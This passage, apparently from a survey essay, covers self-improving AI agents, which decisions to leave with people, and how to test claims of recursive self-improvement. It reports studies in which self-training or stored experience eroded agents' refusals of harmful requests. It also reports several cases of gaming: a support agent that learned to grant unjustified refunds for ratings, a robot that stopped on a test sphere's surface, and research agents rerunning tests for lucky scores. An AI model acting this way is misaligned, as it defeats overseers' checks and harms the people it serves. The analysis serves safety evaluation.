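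Some of this could be tested now. Chen and colleagues propose giving agents goals that are deliberately out of date or badly specified, and scoring them on whether they notice. A test could measure how much evidence an agent needs before it drops such a goal, or whether it ever correctly abandons a project whose scores are still rising. Nobody has built this benchmark yet. One difficulty is that published papers usually leave out abandoned projects, so there are few examples to learn from. Another is that the test's designers would have to decide which goals had gone out of date.

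## Which decisions to leave with people

Someone has to decide what an agent's improvement is for, but that person doesn't also have to write the practice tasks. Of the jobs people still do in these systems, writing those tasks is probably the one they have most reason to give up.

### The case against human task-setting

Cost is the most immediate reason to stop relying on people to design tasks. Absolute Zero (Zhao et al.) argues that experts can't write questions with reliable answers fast enough to keep up with better models. Copying a stronger model's answers is cheaper, but whoever has the strongest model has no stronger one to copy.

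The model may also stop learning from human questions. Group-scored training gains nothing from questions the model always gets right, so a model that had surpassed the people writing its questions would learn little from problems they can solve. This argument is weaker for problems people can state but not yet solve, such as the Riemann hypothesis.

A fixed set of questions also limits the model to what people thought to ask. Agents that write their own questions haven't clearly done better, since R-Zero's proposer ended up mostly rewording its earlier ones.

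David Silver and Richard Sutton make a broader version of this case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) summarises their thesis as a move from learning only from human data to learning from a system's own interactions and observations. According to Crouse's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (2025), they see this as the path to superhuman intelligence. But an agent can learn from experience while people still choose what it works towards. In one of Silver and Sutton's examples, a user asks an assistant to improve their fitness, and the reward depends on measurements such as heart rate and sleep.

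### What people give up

An agent gets better at what it practises, so whoever picks the tasks strongly influences what it becomes. When the agent picks them, people rarely read more than a few. A 500-step run of Absolute Zero can propose 64 tasks of each of three types per step, or 96,000 in all. At a minute per task, reading them would take 1,600 hours.

Practising on puzzles about lists of numbers might change how a model behaves as well as what it can do, so even these puzzles may be worth having people read. While training Llama 3.1 8B, Zhao and colleagues found several worrying passages in its reasoning. In one, which they called an "uh-oh moment", the model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The passage is weak evidence of a new aim, though, because talk of outsmarting others could come from the proposer's job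 of writing difficult puzzles.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested for changes in behaviour more directly by giving harmful requests to Absolute Zero models built on Qwen, before and after self-training. All the models responded safely less often afterwards. When the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually. The self-written tasks contained nothing openly harmful. For one 7B model, extra safety training raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

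These were base models, which had relatively little safety training to lose. The results also don't show that self-set tasks were the cause. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which ordinary fine-tuning on harmless examples weakened a model's safety training, so puzzles written by people might have had the same effect.

### Harmless experience and harmful requests

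Agents can also become less safe without any change to their weights. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had seven models do harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household and keep records of how they did them. The models then received harmful requests and were shown three of these records at each step. On all three safety benchmarks, every model carried out more of the harmful requests than before, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points.

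A longer prompt can make a model less reliable whatever it contains. To rule this out, the team replaced the records with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful browser requests that each model carried out:

| Model | Before | With records of harmless tasks | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
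| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The extra length made little difference, so the content of the records seems to be responsible. They describe how to complete tasks, and the agents followed them in situations where they should have refused. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases that went from safe to unsafe, depending on the model, the records mainly fixed the format of the agent's output, which let it finish a task it had previously failed to complete.

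Records of refusing harmful requests limited the rise, but agents with these records also completed fewer harmless tasks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues followed the agents for at most about 800 steps and saw no recovery.

Shao and colleagues found a larger effect in a coding agent with 480 billion parameters. After three rounds of summarising its own work on SWE-bench Verified, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%. Telling it to treat its memories only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. In both studies the practice tasks came from existing benchmarks, so choosing the tasks for the agent didn't prevent the problem.

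### Groups of agents without outside correction

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make the stronger claim that a group of agents can't keep improving, remain cut off from people and stay safe all at once. They tested two groups built on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. The models in one group trained on questions they wrote for each other, while those in the other pooled what they had learned in a shared memory.

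The team measured safety with 50 harmful requests, worded to get past a model's refusals. In the group that retrained, the responses' average harmfulness rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. It rose more slowly in the group with a shared memory, but that group's accuracy fell faster on questions that test for common false beliefs. The experiment used one small model and had no comparison group with outside feedback, so it doesn't show that isolation caused the decline.

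The theoretical argument uses the same inequality as the information objection to self-training. Without outside input, the models' information about human values can't increase, but it could stay the same. To conclude that it declines, Wang and colleagues also assume that a behaviour becomes less likely when nothing like it appears in a round's training data. If a model shows some kind of safe behaviour once in 10,000 outputs and trains on 1,000 of them, there is a 90% chance that the training data won't include that behaviour. This could explain how rare but important behaviours disappear, but it doesn't make their loss inevitable.

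Experience can also make an agent safer. *SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses records of an agent's completed tasks to revise its safety instructions and skills, and to train the model. It reports a better balance between safety and usefulness than existing methods. People can inspect and undo the revisions to the instructions and skills.

These results give people more reason to keep testing an agent's behaviour than to keep writing its exercises.

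### What to keep, and what it costs

People need to set an agent's overall goal only occasionally, so keeping that decision takes little of their time. If they hand it to the agent, they lose the standard for judging whether its other choices are mistakes. It is harder to make sure that the agent's score still reflects the goal. In one of Shao and colleagues' simulations, a customer-service agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Its behaviour had been stable until then, but by round 60 it had become much less safe because it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings. The company presumably wanted to satisfy customers without giving its money away, but the ratings didn't measure whether a refund was justified.

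Permitted environments take more work to manage, because someone has to set them up and keep them current. An agent that chose its own might bring in software that nobody has checked. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the time, or 69% when told to check for safety first. Restrictions also narrow what the agent can learn. Absolute Zero's rule against programs that involve chance kept its answers easy to check, but it also kept the agent from practicing with such programs. Zhao and colleagues would like future versions to include them.

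Reviewing every task would use up much of the time that automation saves, but people can review a random sample. If 1% of the tasks have a certain fault, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty task. At a minute per task, reviewing the sample takes five hours, while reviewing every task would take 1,600. With no review at all, a badly skewed curriculum could go unnoticed until the agent was in use.

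Even a complete review would miss problems that don't appear in any single task. SEABench consists of 48 sequences of requests to a personal assistant, which can revise its own instructions, memory or tools along the way. The early requests are all ordinary. In one example, the assistant adopted a useful rule in response to feedback on an early task, but in a later task the rule made it disclose access information unnecessarily. An otherwise identical assistant that couldn't revise itself kept the information private. Das and colleagues searched for sequences that would produce such failures, so their results show that all three models they tested can fail this way, but not how often.

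Most systems need an automatic verifier because people can't score thousands of attempts in every round. People can still choose the verifier and check some of its verdicts. If they don't, the agent will be rewarded for exploiting the verifier's mistakes, much as some of Anthropic's research agents retested a model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Checking verdicts is fairly quick for short programs, but for essays or research papers it takes a skilled reader and a lot of time.

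The stopping rule is easier to automate. Wang and colleagues' rule ends training when new data starts to repeat the old, and it worked well without careful tuning. A 4B model's average mathematics score stayed between 52.5 and 53.6 with thresholds from 5% to 30% of the first round's value. But the rule measures repetition, so training would continue while a model became less safe, as long as its data kept changing.

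Running a fixed set of safety tests after each round would cover this gap, though it would take some computing time. Shao and colleagues recommend such tests before any change takes effect, along with a permanent record of changes and a way to restore an earlier version. They would also require human review of any attempt to change the agent's basic goals or safety limits. A sensible arrangement would let the program stop itself but require a person to restart it, because an unwarranted restart could undo the benefit of stopping, while an unnecessary stop only wastes some time.

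Release deserves more human attention than any single round of training, because it affects people who had no part in the training and may be impossible to reverse once others have copied the model. Automating the decision to release would remove the last chance for a person to decide that good test results aren't enough. Leaving that decision with people delays release and could lose customers to a faster competitor.

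### A wait before building the next model

A company can also put a new model to work on its successor without releasing it to the public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The proposed legislation would also require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

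If a company produces a new generation every six months, the wait would take up a third to half of the cycle. The delay would probably be shorter, because researchers and older models could keep working. The wait would give evaluators time to look for changes in behaviour like those that appeared within 20 rounds or 200 steps in the small-model experiments. They could still miss problems that take many months of use to appear, and the wait would achieve little if nobody could extend it after a bad result.

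Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. The suspicion is reasonable, because large AI companies can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than small ones, and Amodei runs a large one. It applies less well to the waiting period, which would mainly slow companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and might give others time to catch up. But if the leading companies defined "much stronger", they could set the threshold just above their own next model.

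## How to tell whether a system really started itself

A waiting period for models that help build their successors makes sense only if someone can tell when a system is improving itself. A higher score after a few rounds doesn't show this, because the gain may have come from people or from a stronger model, and the system may be no better at improving itself than when it began.

In a second survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) say that for self-improvement to count as recursive, a system must do better on tasks, keep its gains, and get better at producing further updates. They find that existing systems keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they make later ones, but that nobody has yet shown reliably accelerating improvement. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that a later version must use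 a change it inherits, since an agent can carry a file of lessons that it never reads.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, checked how often studies report the evidence their claims need. They covered 114 studies, 90 of which describe their own systems as recursively self-improving:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How many of the 90 reported it |
|---|---|---|
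| The final system is better | A gain on tasks that played no part in choosing between versions | 54 |
| Gains build up over rounds | Tests outside the cycle at several rounds | 27 of the 45 that made this claim |
| The process works repeatedly | At least two complete runs, each with an outside test | 20 |
| The system got better at improving | Earlier and later procedures, tried from the same start with the same resources | 4 of the 26 that made this claim |
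| Improvement is speeding up | That comparison repeated over several rounds | Not measured |

An AI assistant did most of the reading. In a random sample that a person also read, only 45% of these studies had proper unseen tests and 14% had repeat runs, so the first and third figures are probably too high.

### The procedure

1. List everything that people or other models supplied, using an inventory like the one for Absolute Zero. Rerun the system without each item in turn, or with an uninformative replacement.
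2. Spend the same amount of computing on ordinary training, and on extra attempts by the starting system.
3. Set aside tests that the agent never sees and that nobody uses to pick the best version.
4. Repeat the whole run several times from the same start.
5. Decide in advance when to test, and keep going for several rounds after the score peaks.
6. Try the result on other kinds of task, and the method on another family of models.
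7. Give the first and latest improvement procedures the same starting system, and compare what they produce.

Removing seeds one at a time can miss those that duplicate each other. If the prompt and the example both show the model how to write a short Python function, deleting either one may change nothing, and the system will seem to need neither. Deleting both would reveal the dependence. The system can't run without some items, such as a verifier, but the tester can replace them with different ones.

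Human repairs during a run also count as help. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a robot system that ran for 123 rounds, with about two human repairs to the surrounding code for every new skill it accepted. The skills passed their tests, yet the robot never completed its target task. The test for reaching an object used a sphere around it, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface.

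A fair comparison of how much computing systems use should include failed attempts and calls to outside models. It should also state which quantity is matched, because two methods that each propose 100 changes may use very different amounts of computing. Only 33 of the 90 studies compared their system with an alternative on a matched budget.

The third step is necessary because a cycle can appear to make progress even when none of its changes helps. Suppose a system tries 99 useless changes and keeps any that beats its best score so far. If the measured scores vary independently at random, it will keep about four changes on average, and its final score will look better by about 2.5 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 2 points, that is a false gain of 5 points. In practice the errors are often correlated, which changes the size of the effect, but running the same cycle with shuffled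 feedback measures it directly.

Unseen tasks don't help much if the judge makes the same mistakes as before. In one self-play experiment that Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite, the model's own judge passed 72% of its answers at first and 94% later, while the share that was correct stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the wrong answers too.

Testing over several rounds can show that a system's gains are shrinking toward zero. In three rounds, a system for reading heart recordings cut its error rate from 39.6% to 21.3% on the data that guided it, while its successive gains on seven outside benchmarks fell from 13.1 points to 3.0 and then 0.4. Improvement on the guiding tasks can also fail almost entirely to carry over to other tasks. One scaffold scored 92.8 on the tasks that guided its development, more than any other version in that study, but averaged 40.3 on unfamiliar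 tasks, within a point of the original scaffold's average.

### A starting score that is too low

Atreja and colleagues reported that when Pioneer Agent raised a Llama model's score on ARC-Challenge from 5.3% to 72.6%, most of the gain came from learning the answer format. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the initial 5.3% is very weak evidence of how much science the model knew.

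A better starting score is the 69.1% that NVIDIA's *Model Information* lists for the same base model on ARC-Challenge with 25 examples in the prompt. The two tests probably differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the training added about 3.5 points to what examples alone could bring out, far less than 67.

The simplest precaution is to show the starting model a few examples of the required format before measuring it. The tester should also try more than one prompt layout. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat template, which marks where the user's turn and the model's turn begin, substantially lowers the scores of two Qwen base models. Training with the template can then recover the lost points, and this recovery looks like learning.

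### Help from a stronger model

Pioneer Agent also relied on stronger models. Its result shows that stronger models can train a weaker one without much human help, but not that the weaker model could have trained itself.

A tester can find out how much a system depends on such help by replacing each outside model with the system's own starting model. ACuRL did nearly as well with a small Qwen model writing its tasks as with GPT-5. If the system fails after the replacement, the outside model may have been passing on its knowledge, or the starting model may be bad at writing tasks in the right form. It helps to check what the learner received, because worked solutions can teach it a subject directly, while a success or failure mark gives it much less information.

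### More reliable, or able to do more?

Training can also raise a score by making answers the model could already produce more likely. Researchers look for this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model makes n attempts at a question and c are right, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose a base model gets 2 of 16 attempts right. Its pass@1 is 2/16, or 12.5%. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 of the 16 attempts, and 3,003 of them miss both right answers, so its pass@8 is about 77%. (Treating 12.5% as the exact success rate would give 66%, but that shortcut comes out too low on average.)

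If a trained model has a pass@1 of 75% on such questions, it does in one attempt roughly what the base model could do in eight. That is a large practical gain, but the trained model may not be able to answer any questions that the base model couldn't. To find out, the tester has to give both models many attempts at each question.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) made this comparison for ordinary reinforcement learning with checked answers. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with many. The paper concludes that every line of reasoning in the trained models was already present in the base models.

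Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, ran the same test on Absolute Zero's 3B and 7B coder models, using programming and competition mathematics problems. The self-trained models again did better with few attempts and the base models with many, although the difference at many attempts wasn't statistically significant. Self-training therefore probably made the models more reliable, without clearly reducing the range of problems they could solve. Their output also became less random during training, which fits this explanation.

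Chae and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that Absolute Zero can make an answer more or less likely but can't introduce one that had zero probability, because it trains only on the model's own attempts. The argument is sound but rules out little, since a language model gives almost every answer some tiny probability. For these very unlikely answers, the paper shows only that each update can multiply their total probability by no more than a limited factor. If that factor were 1.1, then 500 updates could in principle multiply it by more than 10²⁰. In practice, the model never produces these answers in its attempts, so no reward makes them more likely.

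Easier tasks might get around this obstacle, because a model that learns from them could then start to succeed at harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a suitable sequence of tasks can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Its test is whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model couldn't, given the same large number of attempts. A proposer that writes stepping stones is meant to have this effect, but Chae and colleagues found no sign of it in Absolute Zero.

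Multiple-choice questions are unsuitable for this test because, with four options, someone who guesses 16 times will be right at least once 99% of the time.

### When random rewards work too

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points on the MATH-500 benchmark with correct rewards and 21.4 with random ones. A self-improving system built on this model could therefore show a large gain even with a useless proposer and a broken verifier. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on a newer competition.

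One explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation. Training with random or wrong rewards improved scores only slightly on LiveMathBench, a newer test, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

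Another possible explanation is that clipping, which limits how far one update can move the model, favours answers that were already likely, such as those in which Qwen reasons in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that random rewards with clipping mainly change how confident the model is. But other work cited in *Checking the Checkers* argues that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains, and reports gains outside the Qwen family. The studies used different prompts and settings, so the cause is still uncertain.

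A run with random rewards shows how much the model improves for reasons unrelated to the feedback, and only the gain beyond that can count as learning from the verifier. Much of the self-play research in this area used Qwen models, so repeating the comparison with another model family is worth the expense.

### One run in one order

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two methods that store lessons from each task in a written memory without changing the model's weights. An agent running on GPT-5-mini attempted three sets of web-browsing tasks, three times for each setting.

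The results varied a good deal from run to run, and usually more with the memory. The standard deviation rose in 17 of 24 comparisons. On 180 tasks involving GitLab, a site for managing code, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with a memory method called ReasoningBank. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so any single comparison could be misleading, but the overall direction makes sense because an early accident changes the memory, which then affects every later task.

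The order of the tasks mattered even more. In the benchmark's usual order, ReasoningBank raised the average score on WebArena, the main set of tasks, from 54.8% to 56.3%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.23). In random orders, it scored 4.5 points below the agent with no memory. The usual order runs roughly from easy to hard, with success rates of about 75% at the start and below 40% after the first 150 tasks. The benchmark's builders had apparently supplied a curriculum without meaning to, and a list of seeds could easily omit it.

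Vague instructions also led the agent to save bad lessons. One task asked for something to relieve teeth grinding, and the agent was supposed to find a mouth guard on a shopping site. The agent advised seeing a dentist instead, failed, and saved a reminder to gather patient details before giving medical guidance. The model that wrote the memories also kept recommending APIs, because nobody had told it that the agent could only use a browser.

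Ye and colleagues then gave the memory writer the scoring rules, error messages from the websites and clearer instructions. This recovered 31% of the performance lost in the random orders, but the agent still did worse than without a memory. These fixes are also human help, so a tester should add them to the list.

### Getting faster, or merely continuing

Suppose a system gains 6 points in its first round and 10 in its second. Its improvement procedure may have got better, or the first round may have left the agent in a state where progress was easier. A better procedure can also produce smaller gains if the agent is close to a perfect score. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that if the agent's state always determines which procedure it uses, no number of ordinary runs can separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of the state.

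A swap test compares the old and new procedures by applying them to identical copies of one starting system, with the same budget. In a test of MetaRSI, the original procedure added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. MASS also passed a test of this kind. AIDE², an agent for AI research, discovered a procedure that finished at 0.780, compared with 0.782 for one that people had designed. The agent's developers called the result inconclusive. A more common experiment, which *Hyperagents* used, compares a normal run with one in which the first procedure stays frozen. This tests whether letting the procedure change is worthwhile, but it doesn't compare the procedures directly, because the two runs soon reach different states.

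As a further control, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes running the same improvement procedure without what it learned from earlier repairs. If the procedure does just as well, that experience wasn't helping.

One successful swap test shows that a procedure improved once. To show acceleration, the tester has to repeat the test on later procedures. If the first three procedures each add 5 points from the same start, the system is still improving but not getting better at improving. If they add 5, 6 and 7, it is getting better at improving, at a steady rate. Gains of 5, 6 and 9 would suggest that it is doing so at an increasing rate, if the differences are larger than the variation between runs.

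The tester should measure how much work each improvement takes, as well as when it happens. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts a gain as recursive if the successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and requires such gains to continue from system to system. When more agents work in parallel, improvements can come faster even though each one takes more work.

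### The checklist applied to an invented claim

Imagine a company announcing that its agent started from nothing and taught itself to use Celestia. Its score rose from 8% to 60% in four rounds, by 6, 10, 15 and 21 points, so the company says that improvement is accelerating. An outside team runs the following checks, and from the second row on, all its scores come from new tasks with the answer format explained:

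| Check | Invented result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the answer format to the starting agent | It scores 28% instead of 8% | 20 of the 52 points were probably formatting |
| Use new tasks | 26% before training, 48% after | The gain is 22 points |
| Repeat the run three times | 39%, 45% and 48%, an average of 44% | The company had reported its best run |
| Replace the stronger model that wrote the tasks with the agent's own | The average falls to 40% | About 4 points depended on outside help |
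| Remove the automatic judge that people built | No gain | The agent can't yet check its own work |
| Use random rewards | 29% | About 3 points have nothing to do with the feedback |
| Spend the same computing on human-written tasks | 41% | The agent's own tasks are about as useful |
| Allow 64 attempts at each task | 57% before training, 58% after | Most of the gain is in reliability |
| Swap the first and fourth procedures | They add 7.0 and 7.3 points, with a spread of 3 points between runs | There is no evidence of acceleration |

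The company could still fairly say that a pretrained agent, using a judge that people built, wrote its own practice tasks and raised its success rate on new Celestia tasks from 26% to about 40%. It could add that tasks written by people would have produced about the same gain.
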